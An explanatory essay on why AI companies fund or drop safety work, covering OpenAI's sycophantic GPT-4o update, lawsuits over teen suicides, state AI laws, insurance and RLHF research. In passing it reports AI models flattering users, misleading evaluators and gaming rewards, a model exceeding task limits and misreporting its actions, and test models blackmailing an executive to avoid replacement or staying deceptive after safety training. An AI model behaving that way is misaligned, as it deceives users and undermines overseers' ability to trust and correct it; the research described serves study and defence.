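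Ali and colleagues did not interview staff who worked on catastrophic risk, so their study can't show which kind of program has the harder time. People with bad experiences may also have been more willing to talk, although fear of retaliation would have stopped some of them from taking part. The study is useful because it explains how a company can lose safety work without anyone deciding to cut it. Several participants worked around the barriers by avoiding words such as "ethics" and offering to help make a better product.

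### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI's experience in 2025 is better evidence that visible harm can strengthen safety work. On April 25, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and why the company's tests missed it.

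When OpenAI trains a model by reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer combines several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

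Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety tests, asked experienced staff to chat with the model, and gave the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions (an A/B test). The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned people trying to misuse the model. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

The automated tests looked good and users liked the update, but some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* adds that the doubts came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Its members thought the new version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Four employees said users were also more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI chose the measured gain in popularity over the testers' unease and launched the update.

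OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after finishing its release. It called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to its expert testers. In principle, these promises removed two of the barriers Ali and colleagues had found, because testers could now delay a launch without numbers to support them.

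### Whether the change lasted

For a few months OpenAI clearly kept its promise. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI published with its next major model in August, reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the model replacing it scored 0.052, where lower is better. Some improvement on this kind of test was to be expected, because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. Early tests with real users were more convincing, with sycophantic replies falling by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

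OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced in October 2025 that the company would add emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition that same month. OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year, and it brought back a warmer tone because people missed GPT-4o's friendliness.

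The new tests survived this pressure. OpenAI included them in its review of GPT-5.1 and made them harder in March 2026. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes long simulated conversations in which software plays a difficult user and adapts to the model's replies. OpenAI now counted every reply that broke its rules, whereas earlier tests had checked only the last one. It ran these simulations again for its releases in May, August and September. By this time it also faced lawsuits over harm to users, so preventing product harm was no longer its only reason to keep testing.

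The results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, can be used to compare several releases. They show the percentage of replies that followed OpenAI's rules in conversations the company had designed to be difficult.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4 | 98.7 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6 | 96.5 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.1 | 98.8 | 85.2 |
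| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1 | 98.9 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1 | 96.1 | 90.1 |

The June update greatly improved results on self-harm, but the August model lost about half of that improvement. The share of replies that broke the rules rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, an increase OpenAI acknowledged was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway because tests with real users had shown no increase in bad replies. It had given the same reason in March, when GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on self-harm than its predecessor.

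In these decisions, as in April 2025, OpenAI launched a model after giving more weight to reassuring results from real users than to a warning from its other tests. The important difference is that OpenAI looked for harmful replies in 2026, whereas in 2025 it had asked whether users liked the model. Conversations about self-harm are a small share of the total, though, so a limited trial could easily miss a real increase in harmful replies. OpenAI had promised only to consider blocking a launch over bad behaviour, not to block it whenever a score fell.

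OpenAI did use that power when it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety said the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within the limits of a task and reporting what it had done. Deception was on the list of launch-blocking problems from 2025. But an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions also worries business customers and people who fear losing control of AI, so concern for ordinary users was probably not the deciding reason.

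OpenAI dropped the public sycophancy score from its releases of GPT-5.3 Instant and the August 2026 models, although its tests for vulnerable users had grown and become harder in the year after the withdrawal. It may still measure sycophancy internally, and its test for emotional reliance covers part of the problem, but a chatbot can praise a terrible business plan without making anyone dependent on it.

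Visible harm seems to have helped this work at OpenAI more than it helped the team at Microsoft. This may be because OpenAI's product failed in public and had already damaged the company's reputation, whereas Microsoft's staff could only predict such damage. OpenAI also applied the lesson by adding a test before every launch, which does not depend on a separate team with its own budget.

### Central teams and embedded staff

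Microsoft and Meta defended the loss of a central team as a move towards embedding its work in product teams, and there is a good case for embedding. Ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study had their best results when they joined a project at the design stage, which is much easier for someone already on the product team. Product managers also hold the budget for fixes. A central team of seven can't examine everything a company the size of Microsoft sells. A director at one large technology company, who had never consulted its fairness team, told the researchers that small teams could not keep auditing every product.

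Central teams can also be little known within their own companies. The researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI teams. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team at their own company.

The drawback of embedding is that the specialist works for someone who has a launch date to meet. Participants said that asking for delays could put their careers at risk, and one had left a company because he expected to have to blow the whistle on a product without any protection. A specialist with a separate boss can object more safely, but that protection is limited. Microsoft's central team, for example, reported to an executive whose own superiors were demanding speed.

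Embedded staff may also drift into other work. They have fewer colleagues who understand their job, and a lesson from one product may never reach the people building another. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Meyer that Microsoft had spread ethical principles widely through the company, but that this was "probably not long-term stable" without a central team. A Microsoft employee told Platformer that the closure left nobody to consider the design of AI products as a whole.

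The two arrangements can work together. A few participants in Ali and colleagues' study described companies where every project began with a mandatory impact assessment. If the assessment marked a use as sensitive, a committee had to approve it. Embedded staff could do most of the daily work, while a body outside the product group kept the authority to reject a use. Participants generally liked this system and compared it with the security and privacy reviews companies already required. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI also reviewed sensitive uses, so the company kept part of such a system when it closed the ethics and society team.

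To judge whether a safety program has survived the move of its staff into product groups, an outsider would need to know how much time those staff still spend on safety a year later, and whether anyone outside the product group can stop a launch. In its public replies in 2023, Microsoft said how many years its investment had been growing, but disclosed neither of these facts.

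## Lawsuits and statutes as reasons for safety work

Microsoft could decline to tell reporters how much time its embedded staff spent on safety. A company finds it harder to refuse a judge, who can order it to hand over emails and require its executives to testify under oath. If a court decides that the company should have prevented a harm, it can also make the company pay damages. This gives executives a reason to fund safety work even if they care little about the harm itself.

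### How a lawsuit becomes a budget

In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the damage. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for the second requirement. A defendant was careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent.

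Suppose the invented chatbot company could build software that alerts parents when a teenager seems suicidal. The software costs $3 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a death from 20% to 10%. If a death counts as a loss of $50 million, the software prevents an expected loss of 10% × $50 million = $5 million a year. Under Hand's test, the company should build it, and the finance chief has a reason to pay.

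That reason is weaker if some families never sue. If only half sue, the company can expect to save $2.5 million, which is less than the software costs. The harm to teenagers is the same, but leaving the software out is now cheaper for the company.

The type of claim also affects which work a company funds. In a negligence case, a record of careful testing is a defence. Under strict product liability, a company can lose even if it was careful, because the plaintiff only has to prove that a defect caused the harm. A lawyer worried about negligence may be content with a thorough file of tests, but one worried about strict liability needs the tests to lead to a safer product.

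### The suits over teenagers' deaths

Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming relationships with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court in Florida that October. The day she sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots.

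A year later, in October 2025, Character.AI went much further, announcing that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25 and start checking ages (Fortune, 2025). Until the November deadline, it limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day. Ending these chats was a larger sacrifice than adding a filter, because the company sells conversation.

MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025) reports that the company attributed the change to an "evolving landscape around AI and teens" and questions from regulators. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, denied that specific safety concerns had prompted it. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to explain how they tested the effects of companion chatbots on children.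 California had passed a law on such chatbots two weeks before the announcement.

Garcia's case never reached a verdict. Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle in a court filing of January 7, 2026, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. Tech Justice Law, which represents the plaintiffs, still listed the case as active in February, before the 90 days ended.

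Adam Raine, 16, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported their allegation that OpenAI already had technology to cut off users who asked for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. This allegation suits Hand's test well because, if the company had already built the tool, extending it would have cost relatively little.

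OpenAI responded within hours by publishing *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), in which it referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming the Raines. It acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and that ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, an answer that broke its own rules. OpenAI promised to fix this and to introduce parental controls.

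A string of changes followed:

- **Parental controls, September 2025.** Parents can link their account to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) added hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI might call the police in an emergency if it could not reach a parent.
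- **New tests, October 2025.** These covered emotional reliance and mental health emergencies.
- **Age prediction, January 2026.** Software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the age of the account and the times of day when it is active. If the software is unsure, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for teenagers, and adults can remove them by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.
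- **A trusted contact, announced in February 2026.** Adults would be able to name someone for ChatGPT to notify if they seemed to need help.

The new tests led to large measured gains. On difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI scored its August 2025 model as following the rules 27% of the time and its October model 92%. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests, and software graded the answers. Clinicians who compared the October model with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer bad answers on mental health. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

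### Did the lawsuits cause the safeguards?

By OpenAI's account, the Raines' lawsuit did not prompt its parental controls. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a week after the Raines sued over their son's death, the company wrote that it had begun building family features earlier in the year. The Independent read this as an indirect suggestion that the controls were not a direct response to the death. In November, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) to keep improving the technology "independent of any litigation".

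There is some evidence that OpenAI's work began before the suit. It had withdrawn its flattering update four months earlier, and its next major model, released in early August, already did better on sycophancy. A company also can't recruit dozens of psychiatrists and design a system of linked accounts in a week. But a company with a lawsuit pending has good reason not to say that it learned anything from the suit, and two companies announced changes on the same day that a family sued them, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The suits probably did more to set the dates and make the promises public than to start the work. That still matters, because a feature with a public deadline is harder for a product manager to postpone.

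Age prediction also has a commercial use. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explained that the system would let the company "treat adults like adults", and Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content. This probably makes age prediction more likely to last than the other safeguards. Even without the lawsuits, the company would still need to tell adults from children in order to sell adults anything it withholds from children.

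The Raine case has moved slowly. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California joined it with 11 other cases in his *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which also put the cases on hold until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported joining the cases and the Raines opposed it. In August, a year after the Raines sued, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). All the safeguards above came before any court had ruled on whether OpenAI was at fault, so the prospect of damages was enough to prompt them.

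The prospect of lawsuits has grown. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). That week, Tech Justice Law filed further private suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Florida had sued in June, and Texas has filed a similar suit (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

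The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and dangerous medical advice, but also AI agents that commit computer crimes. They cite OpenAI's own disclosures about the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Liability can therefore give companies a reason to work on keeping AI under human control. They have usually justified this work by the fear of catastrophe.

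The states also cite OpenAI's broken promise of computing power for safety research as part of what they call a façade of safety. When the company withheld promised computing power from its Superalignment team in 2023 and 2024, it got bad press and some employees resigned. If the states win on this point, a company that announces a safety program and then neglects it could also owe damages. Companies could avoid that by keeping their promises, but promising less would be less expensive.

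### Research as evidence

A plaintiff who can show that a company knew about a danger has a much stronger case, and may be able to claim punitive damages as well as compensation. The company's own research is often the best proof that it knew. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise the company not to do the research, or not to write down the results.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about a million people a week, based on the more than 700 million weekly users it had claimed in August. In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that the model on sale since August had failed most of a hard test on mental health. These disclosures were very informative to both researchers and lawyers for people who had used ChatGPT in those months.

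The law offers some protection to a company that fixes a problem. California does not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove negligence, because allowing this would discourage repairs. But the state's supreme court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict product liability, which the Raines also claim. The rule also generally covers only the repair, not the study that revealed the fault.

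The best documented cases of companies limiting research concern Meta, which owns Facebook. In a brief unsealed in November 2025, lawyers for US school districts described a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The lawyers alleged that Meta then stopped the work and internally dismissed the findings as tainted by media coverage, although some of its staff thought them valid. One employee compared silence about the results to tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, since people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they gave it up.

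Two months earlier, former Meta researchers Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage had told a Senate subcommittee that company lawyers screened and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called the allegations nonsense and said that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including youth safety.

A ruling in Washington, D.C., is stronger evidence, because a judge had looked at some of the lawyers' messages. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to keep certain communications secret. Lawyers had advised researchers in these communications to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings. The ruling concerned access to documents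 and did not decide whether Meta had harmed anyone.

Meta's own studies have come up at trial. In Los Angeles in February 2026, a plaintiff's lawyers questioned executives about Project MYST, a survey which found that parents' supervision had little connection with how well teenagers controlled their use of social media. The finding is awkward for any company that responds to a lawsuit by pointing to its parental controls. The next month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026), verdicts in New Mexico and California held prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors.

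An executive could learn from this that Meta should have acted on its research, or that it should never have commissioned it. Ignorance is only a partial defence, because courts also ask what a company should have known, and a jury may dislike a company that chose not to look. But if the company did no research, a plaintiff has to rely on outside research, which is often slower and worse because outsiders lack the company's data. Liability is therefore likely to encourage safeguards more than open-ended research. A company can cite a parental control in its defence, but a study of whether the control works may help the plaintiff. Companies may have similar worries about research that deliberately trains a model to misbehave.

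### State laws on catastrophic risk

Lawsuits mostly follow past harm, so they give little reason to work on preventing catastrophes that have never happened. Three US states have passed laws that directly address the risk of such catastrophes. All three apply to the largest developers, which in California and New York means those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
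|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Register with the state; publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, and a yearly audit by an independent body |

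California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must explain how it assesses such risks and what it will do about them, and it has 24 hours to report an incident that threatens someone's life. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of these companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

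Suppose the chief executive of the chatbot company lowers their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 1%, and the company is large enough for these laws to cover it. Without the laws, the company would cut the catastrophe team. Under them, it still needs people to test for dangerous abilities as the framework describes, write the reports and watch for incidents. This work now depends on the legislature's view of the risk rather than the executive's, and the requirement changes only if the legislature votes again.

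The legal duty is narrower than the safety program it protects. None of the requirements in the table sets a number of staff or a share of computing power. A developer in California must follow its own framework, but it can rewrite that framework if it publishes the new version with an explanation within 30 days. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. The required task survives a change in the company's beliefs, but the company largely decides what form the task takes.

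### How the protection could fail

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order can't repeal them. Preemption came up again in October 2026 with a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite wording that was "not precise enough", according to The Next Web.

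Preemption would do the most damage if Congress removed the state duties without replacing them, because catastrophic-risk work would then depend on leaders' beliefs again. A federal law with equal or stronger duties would preserve the protection and spare companies from following three sets of rules. A bill aimed only at state AI statutes might not affect ordinary negligence and consumer protection claims, which rest on much older law.

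The fines are small for companies of this size. A safety team at the invented company costs $20 million a year, so the company would need to expect about 20 violations a year at California's maximum of $1 million each before the fines alone justified keeping the team. A company that cared only about the fines would hire a few people to write documents. Executives may also fear publicity, or that a violation will be used as evidence in a private lawsuit, and either could cost far more than $1 million.

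The most likely failure is that companies will comply only on paper. Meyer and Rowan's account of organizations that adopt rules for appearance would predict this. There are already signs of it at xAI, which published a framework, but outside reviewers could find no meaningful safety team behind it. Illinois's audits are the best remedy in the three laws, since an auditor can ask who ran a test and when. But an auditor who checks a company against its own weak framework may find nothing wrong.

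The FTC can act without a new statute. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. The agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

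The commission is using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. A charge of deception requires a false or misleading statement, so a company that says a lot about safety is more exposed than one that says little. On its own, this power could encourage companies to say less about safety. California's law partly corrects that by requiring large developers to publish a framework. The investigation has not produced a finding against either company, so its effect on safety budgets is still uncertain.

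### Compulsory insurance

Liability also fails when the damage exceeds the company's assets, since the owners don't pay for the excess. Legal scholars call such a company judgment-proof. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that governments could address this by requiring a few major developers to carry catastrophe insurance.

At a 1% yearly chance of disaster, the chatbot company's catastrophe team is worth $10 million to the owners, half of what it costs. Suppose the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, ten times the value of the company. If the company had to insure the full amount and the insurer also put the chance at 1%, the team would reduce the fair premium by $100 million. The premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk, so the company would keep the team even if its chief executive doubted that estimate.

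An insurer can encourage companies to take more care by inspecting them, charging careful ones less, refusing to cover those that ignore its standards, and making each company bear part of its losses. It can also fund safety research, because it gains from every accident the research prevents. Trout weighs these measures against moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else will pay. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this tendency, which grows with the amount of cover.

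Trout expects compulsory insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the customer, and less with product accidents, where customers already punish a careless seller. It would therefore add less to the work that followed the Raine suit than to the work that companies justify by catastrophe. Trout favours requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. The requirement would encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, and bar developers from setting up their own in-house insurers. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

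The hardest objection is about price, because insurers set premiums from past losses and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. An insurer that put the risk at 5% would charge five times as much as one that put it at 1%, and there is little evidence to favor either estimate. Competing insurers might also underprice the risk to win customers, as Trout acknowledges they have done in other fields, or settle for a checklist. Critics of regulation by insurance add that some insurers have encouraged customers to hide information. If AI insurers did the same, they would repeat the trouble with internal research.

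Trout also takes up two political objections, that insurers could become a lobby with its own interests and that legislators might treat the policy as a substitute for safety rules that apply before an accident. A single insurer would remove the pressure to underprice, but a mutual would belong to the companies it is supposed to inspect. Its members would have a reason to watch one another closely, since each would help pay for the others' disasters. But until a disaster came, they would also share an interest in low premiums and mild inspections.

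## Safety research that also makes products more reliable

Courts, legislators and insurers can make a company pay for harm it does to other people. The company also has a commercial reason to fund safety work when the work makes its product better for customers. A method that began as a precaution can then be worth funding even if nobody at the company worries about catastrophe. For this to happen, the method has to fix faults that customers often encounter, soon enough to help the next product, without making the model much less capable.

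The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Safety researchers developed it, and it became a standard part of making a chatbot.

### From safety experiment to chatbot

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but people struggle to write a formula for what they want, and a system may satisfy a bad formula in a harmful way. Instead of writing a formula, the researchers had a person repeatedly watch two short clips of the system's behaviour and pick the better one. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with about 900 of these choices, which took a person less than an hour.

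Training a chatbot this way takes several steps:

1. Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. If a user asks it a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common in that text.
2. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them.
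4. Engineers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score.
5. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with this formula:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

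If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. If the gap is 3, the chance is 95%. Engineers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. In the last step, they subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot drifts too far from the model that learned to imitate good answers. Without the penalty, the chatbot may learn to produce strange text that the reward model scores highly but people would hate.

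In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, released that November, used nearly the same method. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) explain in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that a model trained this way responds to what the user is asking for, while one without this training just continues the text. The model trained on feedback is also less likely to offend people.

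From then on, people no longer had to believe in catastrophic risk to have a reason to use the method. If OpenAI's leaders had decided in 2023 that AI would never be dangerous, they would still have paid people to rank answers.

### Answers that people can't check

Human feedback rewards answers that people approve of, and people can approve of bad answers. In the 2017 research, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users for a similar reason, since users' ratings probably rewarded agreement.

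The problem gets worse as the work gets harder to check. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by giving people a few minutes to judge a model's answers. After training on human feedback, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on questions about a long text and 18 points more often on programming problems.

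Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. People need to supervise systems whose work they can't fully understand, and hiring enough supervisors may be too expensive. Delaney and colleagues describe three proposed solutions. One uses AI to judge answers against rules people have written, as Anthropic does with its "constitution". In debate, two copies of a model criticize each other's reasoning and a person picks the winner. Iterated distillation and amplification gives a person many copies of a trusted AI system as assistants, trains a stronger system to imitate the whole group, then repeats the process.

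Companies already use AI judges because they are cheap and improve existing chatbots. Debate and the third method might take years to become useful, so Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on techniques with quicker and more certain returns. Consistent with this, OpenAI kept using human feedback in its products but closed the Superalignment team, which had been working on scalable oversight. Improving reliability gave companies a reason to fund the version of the method that worked on current models, but much less reason to work on the problem that had originally worried safety researchers.

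### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues wanted to know which safety research companies would do anyway, so that governments and charities could pay for the rest. They collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. They searched the companies' websites and a large online archive, and counted a paper from the archive if its first author worked at one of the companies. They assigned each of the 80 papers to the topic it fitted best.

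| Topic | Aim | Papers | Share | Commercial use, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including of work that is hard to check | 31 | 39% | Much more helpful chatbots |
| Interpretability | Understand what happens inside a model | 19 | 24% | Indirect, through better-designed models |
| Robustness | Keep systems working on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | Sales where mistakes are expensive |
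| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | 11% | Some lessons for making models more capable |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 | 4% | Possibly negative, if agents become less effective |
| Honest AI | Make models report what they believe | 3 | 4% | Fewer false answers |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe for reasons people can prove or verify | 2 | 3% | Little in the near future |
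| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Little, except that wider use becomes acceptable |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build models with a known fault in order to study it | 1 | 1% | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% | Agents that cooperate well |

The first four topics account for 69 of the 80 papers. To explain the pattern and predict how it would change, Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives. The first was reputation, which helps a company win customers and recruit staff. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted a persona called Sydney and threatened users, which showed the value of robustness. The second was regulation, including rules that a company expects but doesn't yet face. European privacy law, for example, gives people a right to have their data erased, and unlearning might let a company comply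 without retraining a model from scratch. The third was usefulness, which is close to the reliability justification.

Usefulness explains why human feedback came first, but it fits some other topics less well. Honest AI would be extremely valuable to customers but had only three papers. Some of its methods were still very theoretical, and a company might also keep quiet about research that improved its products. Interpretability came second, although its benefits to customers were indirect. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that its values and history might explain this better than incentives that all companies share.

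The incentives can also distort research. A company gains from publicly passing a safety test, and failing one could harm its reputation. Delaney and colleagues therefore wanted governments and charities to support evaluation work even though companies were already doing plenty of it. Paying outside testers is only a partial solution, because they may try to attract clients by making their tests easier.

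The counts exclude unpublished work, which matters most for robustness, since publishing defences can help attackers. They also understate DeepMind's interest in multi-agent safety. The search missed Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, partly because the title lacked the right keywords. An early version of the study left out other papers because of a coding error, which the researchers corrected in September 2024.

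### The topics they expected companies to neglect

Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would remain reluctant to work on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They expected somewhat more research on honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

The term "model organisms" comes from biology, where researchers study mice when experiments on people would be too difficult or risky. AI researchers can likewise give a simple model a dangerous trait and check whether safety methods remove it. In an experiment published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to be deceptive and found that the models generally stayed deceptive after standard safety training.

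A company has several reasons to avoid such experiments. Customers don't ask for them, the press may report that the company is building deceptive AI, and the results could persuade legislators to regulate. The research could also increase the company's legal exposure, because a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if it demonstrably knew how its product might be unsafe. Meta's lawyers had similar concerns about research on teenagers.

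The obstacle in multi-agent safety is that nobody knows whom to blame. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between trading programs helped to briefly erase roughly a trillion dollars of stock market value. If AI agents from five companies caused something similar, each company could blame the other four, so none would gain much by preventing it.

Safety by design would require companies to abandon or greatly change how they build AI, perhaps in favour of systems with mathematical proofs about their behaviour. The first such systems might be less capable than their competitors. The British government had put £59 million into this approach, so it did not depend on companies. One branch of the field, agent foundations, tries to define ideas such as agency and optimization precisely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had long been one of its main supporters,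 moved away from it after becoming pessimistic about getting results in time. Because the research had no customers, this change of belief was enough to end the institute's support.

### What companies published next

The prediction about model organisms soon looked wrong. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a model they trained to exploit the errors of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's inner workings or training data.

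That June, *Agentic Misalignment*, also from Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Some threatened to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. The researchers had not trained the models to do this, but the study still fits Delaney and colleagues' definition of the topic, which includes simple demonstrations of worrying behaviour.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that models trained to give wrong advice in a narrow area, such as health, began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. The researchers traced the misbehavior to a pattern inside the model and could reverse it with a few hundred good examples.

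At least two companies clearly did more work on model organisms than their incentives in 2024 seemed to justify, though these studies can't show what share of safety research now goes to it. Leaders' beliefs partly explain this, especially at Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues left values out of their analysis because they could not tell how general concern about AI would affect which topics companies chose, and because they thought profit might come to matter more. They made an exception for Anthropic, which they thought might continue with model organisms against its commercial interests.

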